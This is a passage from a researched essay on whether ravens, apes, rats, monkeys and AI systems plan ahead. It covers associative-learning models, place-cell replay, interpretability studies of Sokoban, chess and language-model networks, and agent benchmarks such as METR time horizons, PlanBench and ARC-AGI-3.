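In Lind's model, a choice depends on the stimuli the animal currently perceives. The crows chose from the same five objects whichever device they had seen earlier, so each tool would have a single value. Such a learner should mostly take the stick, which was always wrong. Even if it gave up on the stick, it would average at most five correct choices out of ten, because taking the stone more often would mean taking the hook less often. Learning during the test would not have helped much either, because the two problems alternated,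 so the tool that had just worked was wrong on the next trial.

Three of the four crows did better than that, and the best crow's result in particular is strong evidence that her choices depended on more than a fixed value for each tool.

An associative account could still explain the results if it treated the memory of the device as part of the stimulus. "Stone, after seeing the platform box" could then have a high value, and "hook, after seeing the platform box" a low one. A value learned while using the stone on the box would have to carry over to a choice made five minutes later in another compartment. That is possible, but a learner that did this would need abilities that the 2018 model lacks, and the simulations of apes and ravens provide no evidence that it would succeed.

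### From could to did

Lind concludes that nobody can rule out an associative explanation of the ape and raven results. Stockholm University's announcement went further, saying the study rejects the idea that ravens and great apes plan as humans do. The simulations support Lind's more cautious conclusion, because they show that a learner without foresight could have passed these tests. Passing them therefore doesn't prove that an animal plans, but a raven with foresight could also have passed.

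In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that when results in research on animal minds are consistent with one interpretation, that doesn't rule out another. They see this as one reason why disputes such as the one about crows and their tools remain unresolved. They direct this criticism at the claim that animals use mental representations, but it applies equally to a simulation that matches the data.

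The sceptics have one advantage, because nobody doubts that ravens learn by association, whereas planning would be an additional process. The training must have given the stone or the token some value, whether or not the birds also planned. But that value need not have controlled their choices. People have learned values too, and in the two-stage task that Dolan and Dayan describe, their choices reflected a mixture of stored values and planning.

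Lind also finds it paradoxical that associative learning gets credit in artificial intelligence for beating people at video games, Go and chess, while animal researchers dismiss it as too simple. The video games are a fair comparison, but the board games are a poor one because the programs that played them also searched ahead through possible moves. The title of the Go paper that Lind cites mentions "tree search". Those programs' success therefore doesn't show how far a program can get with stored values alone.

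He is more persuasive about self-control, which experimenters often treat as a separate mental ability. Shore crabs, sunfish and great tits all learn to pass up poor prey when better prey is plentiful. Young predators learn to wait and stalk, and waiting can gain value if a catch tends to follow. A raven that leaves food on a tray may have learned something similar.

The devaluation test would separate the two explanations better than another long delay. Suppose a raven learns that a stone gets it one food and a stick gets it another. The experimenter lets it eat its fill of the first food, with neither tool present, then offers it both tools. In Lind's equations, a food's value has an effect only when the bird receives that food, so the value of taking the stone would not change. A raven that represented what each tool would bring should switch to the stick. Lind recommends testing without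 rewards, as devaluation studies do. Neither Kabadayi and Osvath nor Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test.

Scrub-jays have already passed a similar test, in the experiment with hidden crickets that spoiled sooner than expected. Lind's model could not adjust as the jays did, because it stores what things are worth but not what leads to what. He excludes experiments on food-hiding birds because the results probably depend on inherited specialisations and the model does not yet include changes in appetite. But an inherited urge to hide food doesn't explain how the jays combined two separate memories.

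### A learner that plans without looking ahead

Lind says his simulated animals plan in an operational sense, which considers only what an animal does. They pick up a stone that gets them valuable food later, although the food is absent when they choose. He argues that any learning model with conditioned reinforcement can meet Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of planning. Yet his model can't simulate different outcomes, travel mentally in time or reorganise what it has stored.

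He is right about the definition, and this makes the definition a poor way to tell planning from reacting. A simulated raven that values a token at 5.98 stores only that number, which earlier rewards have raised. It has no record of the person who will want the token, the food that person will give or the wait in between. A learner that has no later states to compare doesn't plan in the full sense, even if it prepares well.

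## Can looking ahead be detected inside a brain or a neural network?

A raven that plans and a raven that follows learned values can make the same choices, so any difference between them lies in what happens inside the bird as it chooses. Neuroscientists can record part of this activity in a rat or a monkey, while researchers who have a copy of a neural network can read every number it computes.

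### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is decoding, in which researchers read a future state from present activity. This isn't enough to show that a system looks ahead, just as a falling barometer can be used to predict tomorrow's rain even though it responds only to current air pressure.

Timing evidence is better, because activity that appears before the behaviour it corresponds to can't simply be a record of what the subject has just done. It may still be a side effect. For example, a sprinter's heart speeds up before the starting gun, but the faster heartbeat doesn't cause her to run.

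The strongest evidence comes from changing the future that a brain or network represents and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. The change has to match because almost any damage to either one alters behaviour somehow. If researchers replace a represented goal on the left with one on the right and the subject then goes right, the representation was guiding its behaviour. The devaluation test uses similar logic.

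Even a successful intervention doesn't establish planning in the full sense, because an animal or a network could represent a single future and act on it without comparing it with any other.

### Place cells and the route ahead

Much of the evidence of looking ahead in animal brains comes from the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one particular spot. Researchers who record many place cells at once can work out a rat's location from the firing alone, and can also notice when the firing corresponds to a different location.

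When a rat pauses, place cells that fired one after another along a route often fire again in the same order, compressed into about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Researchers call this replay. According to *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, they first saw it during sleep and usually interpret it as a way of consolidating memories. Some sequences, however, represent places the animal has not yet experienced.

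In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported sequences of place-cell activity in rats that seemed to represent future paths. Before a rat set off across an open arena for a remembered goal, the sequences tended to run from its position to the goal, and they predicted the path it then took. This is both decoding evidence, because the path was read from neural activity, and timing evidence, because that activity came before the movement.

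By contrast, Gillespie and colleagues found in 2021 that replay before a choice reflected rats' past experience more than what they chose next. Replay was more often of places where they had earlier received rewards and places they had not visited lately.

The two findings may be compatible. When a goal stays in one place, the rat is heading to where it found food before, so replay of past rewards would look much like a plan. Raby's experiment with jays had the same problem. Still, a memory of past rewards doesn't easily explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences matched the particular path the rats took.

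*Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports that ripples, the brief bursts of activity that accompany replay, quickly came to represent a goal the animals had learned, but that the sequences that occur during movement did not become directed towards it.

*Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a computer model that stores a map and a memory of the goal but no individual routes. The model produces sequences that lead to the goal, including along new routes over familiar ground. This is one way a brain might find a route it has never taken, but it also means that a sequence can lead to the goal without any comparison between routes.

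People show similar signs of looking ahead. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* reports that when volunteers planned routes, their hippocampal activity was more alike for two routes to the same goal than for two that overlapped just as much but ended at different goals. As the volunteers navigated, their hippocampal activity represented the main decision point ahead in a pattern specific to their goal.

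Evidence from interventions is harder to get. In 2023, Lai and colleagues used a brain interface that let rats control a virtual environment with their hippocampal activity. The rats could activate representations of distant places without walking to them, which makes it hard to dismiss such activity as something that just happens while a rat rests. But the rats earned rewards by producing the activity itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a rat in an ordinary maze chooses its route by activating representations of distant places, or that changing the represented place would change the route.

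Disabling the hippocampus tests whether navigation depends on it. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* acknowledges that lesions, drugs and genetic changes all support a role for the hippocampus in mapping space, but it reports that animals could take new routes to a fixed goal while their hippocampus was not working. Place-cell sequences may still help when a goal moves or is new. But they can't be the only way to find a new route, so their absence doesn't show that an animal is merely reacting.

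### Monkeys that judge their own chances

Planning sometimes requires estimating one's own future performance as well as the world. A climber choosing between two routes needs to know which is shorter and which she can manage. Psychologists call this kind of self-assessment prospective metacognition.

*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D’Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) tested it in four macaques. The monkeys earned juice by judging whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Before each judgement, they chose between two clouds. In one, all the dots moved together, so the judgement was easy, but a correct answer had only a 10% to 90% chance of earning juice, which the number of dots indicated. In the other, a correct answer always earned juice, but as few as 3% of the dots moved together, which could make the judgement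 very hard. After the choice, the researchers rotated the chosen cloud by 90 degrees so that the monkey could not work out the answer in advance.

The monkeys chose the harder judgement more often when it was less difficult or when the alternative was unlikely to bring a reward. One of the four did not respond to difficulty this way over the full range, but all four did when the researchers left out the hardest clouds. People taking a similar test gave about equal weight to their own chances and to the odds of a reward, whereas the monkeys gave less weight to their own chances.

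Miyamoto and colleagues compared clouds that were equally hard to judge. The monkeys judged them more accurately when they had turned down a good alternative to do so than when the alternative was poor. A fixed, learned value for each level of difficulty, like the value Lind's simulated ravens learned for a stone, can't explain this difference.

The monkeys may have sensed on a given trial that they were likely to succeed. A simpler explanation is that they saw the dots more clearly on that trial, which would make them both more willing to choose the cloud and better at judging it. Miyamoto and colleagues found that a monkey's general willingness to take the harder option in a session did not predict the improvement. This makes a general change in effort a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out changes in attention from one trial to the next.

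Brain scans of three of the monkeys showed that activity in a frontal region called area 45a tracked the monkey's chance of judging correctly. The activity appeared while the monkey was choosing, before it made the judgement, and peaked sooner if the monkey went on to choose the harder cloud. A neighbouring region, area 47/12o, tracked the chance of reward instead. The scans provide decoding and timing evidence for two quantities a planner would need, but they don't show that the monkey represented the coming judgement itself.

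Miyamoto and colleagues also disrupted each area with ultrasound, which can show whether a monkey needs that area to make these choices. This is less precise than replacing one represented future with another, which researchers can do much more easily in a neural network than in a brain.

### A puzzle solver with no search built in

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is known to look ahead because its programmers wrote the search themselves. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well. A related program, MuZero, runs the same kind of search on a learned model of the game.

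Some networks have no built-in search procedure. They turn the current position into a move through layers of arithmetic, and any look-ahead has to develop during training. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) studied a network of this kind that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network had a memory laid out like the board and repeated its calculation three times before each move. It learned by a model-free method, with no instructions to search.

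After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Another network, with a built-in way to simulate future moves, solved 84%. The first network's success rate dropped by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of the usual four. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start to give it more time to calculate.

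Guez and colleagues took a behaviourist approach and looked for three effects they expected from planning: success in new situations, learning from little data and a benefit from extra thinking time. The network showed all three. But a large set of learned rules of thumb might also produce these effects, so, as with the ravens, the question was whether the network was planning or following such rules.

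Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to examine a network of the same design. A probe is a small program trained to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave the square, if any did. The probes had only 160 parameters each, so they could do little calculation of their own, but they did far better than similar probes given only the board.

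Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They became more accurate as the network computed for longer, even while the board stayed the same. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. This resembles comparing alternatives, but Bush and colleagues give examples of it without measuring how often it happens.

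The researchers then changed the represented plan. They designed levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and without interference the network took the short one. They altered the activations to represent squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as "go this way". In a second set of levels, they did the same for the route of a box. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route.

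| Where the researchers intervened | Player's route, learned pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so it is not hard to push the network off its usual route. Still, the learned patterns worked much better. Bush and colleagues marked only the first square of the player's long route, and the network supplied the rest. In the examples they show, the represented plan changed on squares they had not touched. This suggests that marking squares "never" at every step did more than block the short route like a wall.

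This is good evidence that the network plans. It also shows that model-free training can produce a system that doesn't choose its actions in a model-free way. Lind's simulated ravens also learned from reward, but only the Sokoban network internally represents a route that a probe can detect.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report a representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them. They also found that the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level. Pacing makes no progress on the puzzle but gives the network more time to compute, and training had rewarded it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that many of the separate grids of numbers in the network's memory directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or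 later on.

Sokoban suits this kind of study unusually well because a network whose memory is laid out like the board can store a plan by marking the route on it. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in another network design and another game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### The chess network's next move but one

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built like AlphaZero, with a network that suggests moves and a search that tests them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Even so, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

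"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the network of the chess engine Leela represents a player's second move while it is choosing the first. The study started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500. It excluded any puzzle that a weaker network could solve, because these might not need look-ahead, and any that Leela got wrong. In each remaining puzzle, the player has a single winning move, the opponent replies and the player moves again.

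A probe could identify that second move with 92% accuracy. A similar probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights found the square where the move would land only 15% of the time, so the information the first probe used came from what Leela had learned.

To see whether Leela used the information, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied Leela's activations for the altered position into its processing of the original, one square at a time. In one layer, copying the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role in the test, chosen separately for each puzzle, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

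They also traced how information travelled through the attention heads in Leela's network, which copy it from one square to another. One head often copied information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Blocking this single connection, one number among about 1.5 million similar ones, lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads followed the moves of particular pieces, and blocking the relevant ones often had a comparable effect, apparently because the network could no longer compute what the piece would do after its second move.

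These experiments are strong evidence that Leela's representation of a future move affects its choice of the present one. But the 92% figure applies only to hard puzzles that Leela solves, which make up about one in forty of the original set. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They tested a single line of play, so their results don't show whether the network compares different lines.

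*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela considers several lines of play and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from one position to another. That brings Leela closer to planning in the full sense.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, however. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move keeps only some residual probability. It concludes that look-ahead still works normally in these puzzles, but learned preferences override it. Similarly, people sometimes see that a shortcut is closed and turn into it anyway out of habit. Finding a plan inside a system therefore doesn't prove that the plan controls what the system does next.

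Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a hypothetical network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Leela is also relevant to this question, because the version of its network in these experiments learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version. It could have done this with rules of thumb alone, but it seems to have learned to do some look-ahead of its own in hard positions.

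### Choosing the rhyme before the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could write a rhyming couplet by improvising the second line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined whether Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme in advance.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude might write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used a second network to break Claude's activations into parts that people can interpret. At the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, they found parts that corresponded to "rabbit".

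When the researchers suppressed those parts, Claude much more often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert "green", which doesn't rhyme, and Claude would end the line with it.

The change in the middle of the line is the most interesting part, because a model that only stored a word for later use could replace "rabbit" with "habit" without changing anything before it. Here the intended ending seems to have affected the words leading up to it. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outside researchers can't examine.

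Better evidence would be useful in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, people can monitor the reasoning a model writes down, but not a plan that exists only in its activations. They count a model as planning in this hidden way only if a representation of a later word causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that lead up to it.

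### How common is it, and does it grow with scale?

Maar and colleagues looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, such as "pain" and "sick". They then strengthened this difference slightly and added it to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

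To test whether the earlier words in the second line of a couplet had been chosen to lead up to the rhyme, researchers removed the line's last word and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model tested still produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though it no longer had anything to rhyme with.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. A model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. When they steered a model from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, as expected if the coming noun affects the article. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more, though weaker in small models.

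Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious. They studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and gave them unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is more common in English. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" when the upcoming noun required it.

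Some parts of the models represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Removing these parts made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely in cases where a model had chosen the wrong article, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The same changes made almost no difference when the right answer was "a". This makes sense, because a model that writes "a" by default doesn't need to represent the coming noun to choose the article.

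Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a word like "accountant" is linked to "an" only by a direct association. They changed the "accountant" parts of the network while preventing the rest from responding. The effect became much weaker, so most of it had passed through other parts of the network.

With couplets, the same models did much less planning. The largest produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and the researchers could switch it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. The model had the rhyme sound available but seldom used it to choose earlier words. It usually seems to have written most of the second line before using the first line to find the rhyme.

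The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where the model occasionally represented "night" before it wrote the phrase. When the researchers added such representations to the opening of a simple story, the larger models sometimes changed the surrounding words to fit. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest Qwen-3 model they examined.

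Maar and colleagues' conclusion sounds much stronger than Hanna and Ameisen's, partly because their test was easier to pass. They tested whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, which requires only a slight tendency. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the old line did. Planning for rhymes therefore seems to be common but usually weak. A slight tendency in a small model shouldn't count as much as the route in the Sokoban network.

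### When the future is only a by-product

Language models learn by predicting text, so a critic can object that any information about upcoming text inside a model is a by-product of prediction. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the coming numbers, but continuing the series takes no planning. Probes can also find information that a network never uses.

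In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this objection in 14 open models. They first trained probes on ordinary text. The probes did worse the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequency. So language models don't generally carry a readable version of their next sentence.

In couplets, by contrast, a probe at the line break in the larger models could predict the rhyming word far better than probes could predict later words in ordinary text, even though the rhyme came about eight tokens after the break on average. The line break's advantage over the next position also grew with model size. In Google's Gemma-3 models, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest to 38 in the largest.

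But the last word of the first line already determines the rhyme, so activations at the line break might contain that sound only because the network had just processed the word. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at either the last word or the line break with those from a line ending in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They then counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. The table shows the results for four of the models when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

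| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the line break. In the other 13 models, changing this information altered the rhyme at most 7% of the time. In the Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

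These results confirm that information about the future can be easy to decode from a place in the network where it has almost no influence. They also show that size alone doesn't produce the effect, since the model with 70 billion parameters lacked it. However, the experiment used only five pairs of lines and one kind of task. Maar and colleagues also found a clear effect at the line break in an older 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Ma and Rui did not test.

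The changes at the last word are harder to interpret. Maar and colleagues treat them as changes to a plan, but they could equally be changes to the model's representation of the text it was given, like replacing "fright" with "fear" in the input. Even a model that doesn't plan, and picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, would then switch rhymes.

The absence of an effect at the line break doesn't rule out planning either. A poet can choose each word with the rhyme in mind by repeatedly glancing back at the first line, without making a separate note of the rhyme. Whether a model plans depends more on whether the rhyme affects the words before the last one than on where the model stores it, so tests of the middle of the line are more informative than any probe.

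### Why the distances differ so much

The Sokoban network represents its actions about 50 steps ahead and the chess network up to seven moves, while most of the language models prepare for a word or a short phrase. Some researchers have argued that language models can't look further ahead. Maar and colleagues cite the argument that a system that takes a constant time to produce each token can't be reasoning in a principled way. The strongest version of that argument is contradicted by Leela's chess network, which also does a fixed amount of calculation for each move but still looks ahead. A fixed amount of calculation probably does limit how far ahead a network can look.

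Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training explains part of the difference. During its basic training, a language model predicts each token of a text that someone else has written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. But when a Sokoban player pushes a box into a corner, the box is stuck there for the rest of the level.

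If this is right, language models that learn from the results of their own actions, through reinforcement learning, should be under more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that models trained further to follow instructions scored higher on planning than their base versions. This is consistent with the idea, but the training also made the models better at rhyming, so it isn't a direct test. A better test would continue training two copies of one model, one with consequences for its own mistakes and one without, and compare how far ahead a word represented inside each copy affects what it writes.

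## Does finishing a long task show that an AI system plans?

A language model that works on a long job usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness starts by giving the model a task and a description of the current situation. The model writes text that often ends in a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a program. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write the next call. This loop repeats until the model marks the job finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. The model and harness together make up an AI agent.

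An AI system can finish a long task without planning. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the first error message, changes the line it mentions and runs the tests again. After 200 rounds the program works. The agent made each change in response to the current error message and never had to represent what the program would be like two changes later.

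In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls most current AI agents reactive for another reason: something outside them, such as a request or a schedule, starts them. That is a fair point about initiative, but it doesn't show how an agent chooses its steps once it has started. A taxi driver who compares three routes is planning, even though the passenger chose the destination.

### How retries can replace foresight

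Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing it. Now suppose the agent can notice a failed step and try once more, with the same chance of success. Both attempts at a step fail only one time in 10,000, so the agent's chance of finishing the task rises to 0.9999^100, or about 99%.

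The table also gives the task length, in steps, at which the agent would succeed half the time. In the middle row, the agent can retry after only half of its mistakes, because the other half go unnoticed or do lasting damage.

| Recovery from mistakes | Success on 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | about 69 steps |
| One retry for half of them | 60% | about 137 steps |
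| One retry for all of them | 99% | about 6,930 steps |

The agent in the last row looks no further ahead than the agent in the first row, but it can manage tasks a hundred times as long simply by checking what it has just done.

Retries work this well only if a failed attempt changes nothing and the next attempt doesn't fail for the same reason. They also need an environment that doesn't change on its own between attempts. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes the actions an agent chooses from those its environment performs regardless, such as the movements of other cars. Because those cars keep moving, a driver who pulls out at the wrong moment may not get another attempt.

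Retries don't help if the first choice settles the outcome and can't be undone. For example, an agent might have to convert a file to one of four formats and delete the original, do 98 more steps, and then open the file in a program that reads only one of the formats. An agent that picks a format without considering the last step will succeed about a quarter of the time, however carefully it checks the rest of its work. To do better, it has to know which format the last step needs before it converts the file. Even an agent that does better may have learned from earlier jobs that this format usually works, much as an ape may have learned to like a certain tool. The best test is therefore a short task with an unfamiliar and irreversible first choice, rather than a long task with many chances to recover.

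### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can finish comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It takes a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

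Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each agent. The probability is 50% when *a* = *b* × log *t*, and METR calls that value of *t* the agent's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore require fairly few decisions from the agent.

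By May 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had, but the uncertainty was large even below 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January release had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

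The figures also depend on how researchers analyse them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time of the horizons hardly changed between methods, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

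METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of their designs useful. This weakness may have little to do with planning, since someone can choose a project that isn't worth doing and still plan it well.

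Better measurements would not make the horizon a measure of planning. METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. This requires a good memory but may require very little thought about the future. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. Reliability and adapting to mistakes are also what make longer tasks possible in the retry example.

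An agent that makes a poor first choice in these tasks can also usually go back and make another. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that few of the tasks involve a scarce resource and very few are "punishing".

Some long tasks, though, require more than retrying. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, an agent with a horizon of about two hours would succeed on roughly half its attempts at each two-hour task. METR makes six attempts at each task, so the agent would succeed every time on about one such task in 64. But GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of that length and always failed on another third. Some of those tasks must have required something that GPT-5 couldn't do, however often it tried. That might have been planning or knowledge of a particular programming tool, and we can't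 tell which from the horizon.

Figures from everyday work have the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of the time at launching it. Monitoring mostly means reacting when something goes wrong, so agents that react better than they plan would produce roughly this result, but the tasks probably differ in other ways too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, far below the benchmark figures. He takes this as evidence that real work is messier than a benchmark, and messy work can make good planners fail as well as poor ones.

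### Tests that leave no room for retries

Researchers can keep a model from recovering from mistakes by asking for the whole plan in advance. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with problems from an older branch of AI research. In Blocksworld, for example, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. It writes out every move before it learns whether any of them works, so it can't succeed by responding to results.

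GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems. When the researchers replaced the words for the blocks and moves with unrelated ones but kept the rules, it solved almost none. Changing the names doesn't affect a conventional planning program, so GPT-4 seems to have relied on its familiarity with stories about blocks. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but fewer than a quarter of the larger problems that needed at least 20 moves.

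Those results are out of date, and newer models are much stronger. The test with disguised words is still useful because, like giving an ape an unfamiliar apparatus, it makes the task harder to solve by repeating a learned solution.

A task that requires a long list of moves doesn't necessarily test planning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Accuracy collapsed once the stack was large enough. But although a tower of ten disks takes 1,023 moves, a short rule gives every one of them, so a simple program can solve the puzzle without foresight or comparing possible moves. A model can also fail such a test because it loses its place. Critics objected that models had run out of space to write their answers and that some of the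 other puzzles had no solution.

### One model with two scores

PlanBench and the Apple puzzles include the rules. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and then reach that goal. The best AI system scored less than 1% at launch.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows some of the scores, grouped by how much reasoning the researchers requested.

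| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should have been little private reasoning for the Provider Adapter to preserve, so another of its features, perhaps the condensed history, probably accounts for much of the gap.

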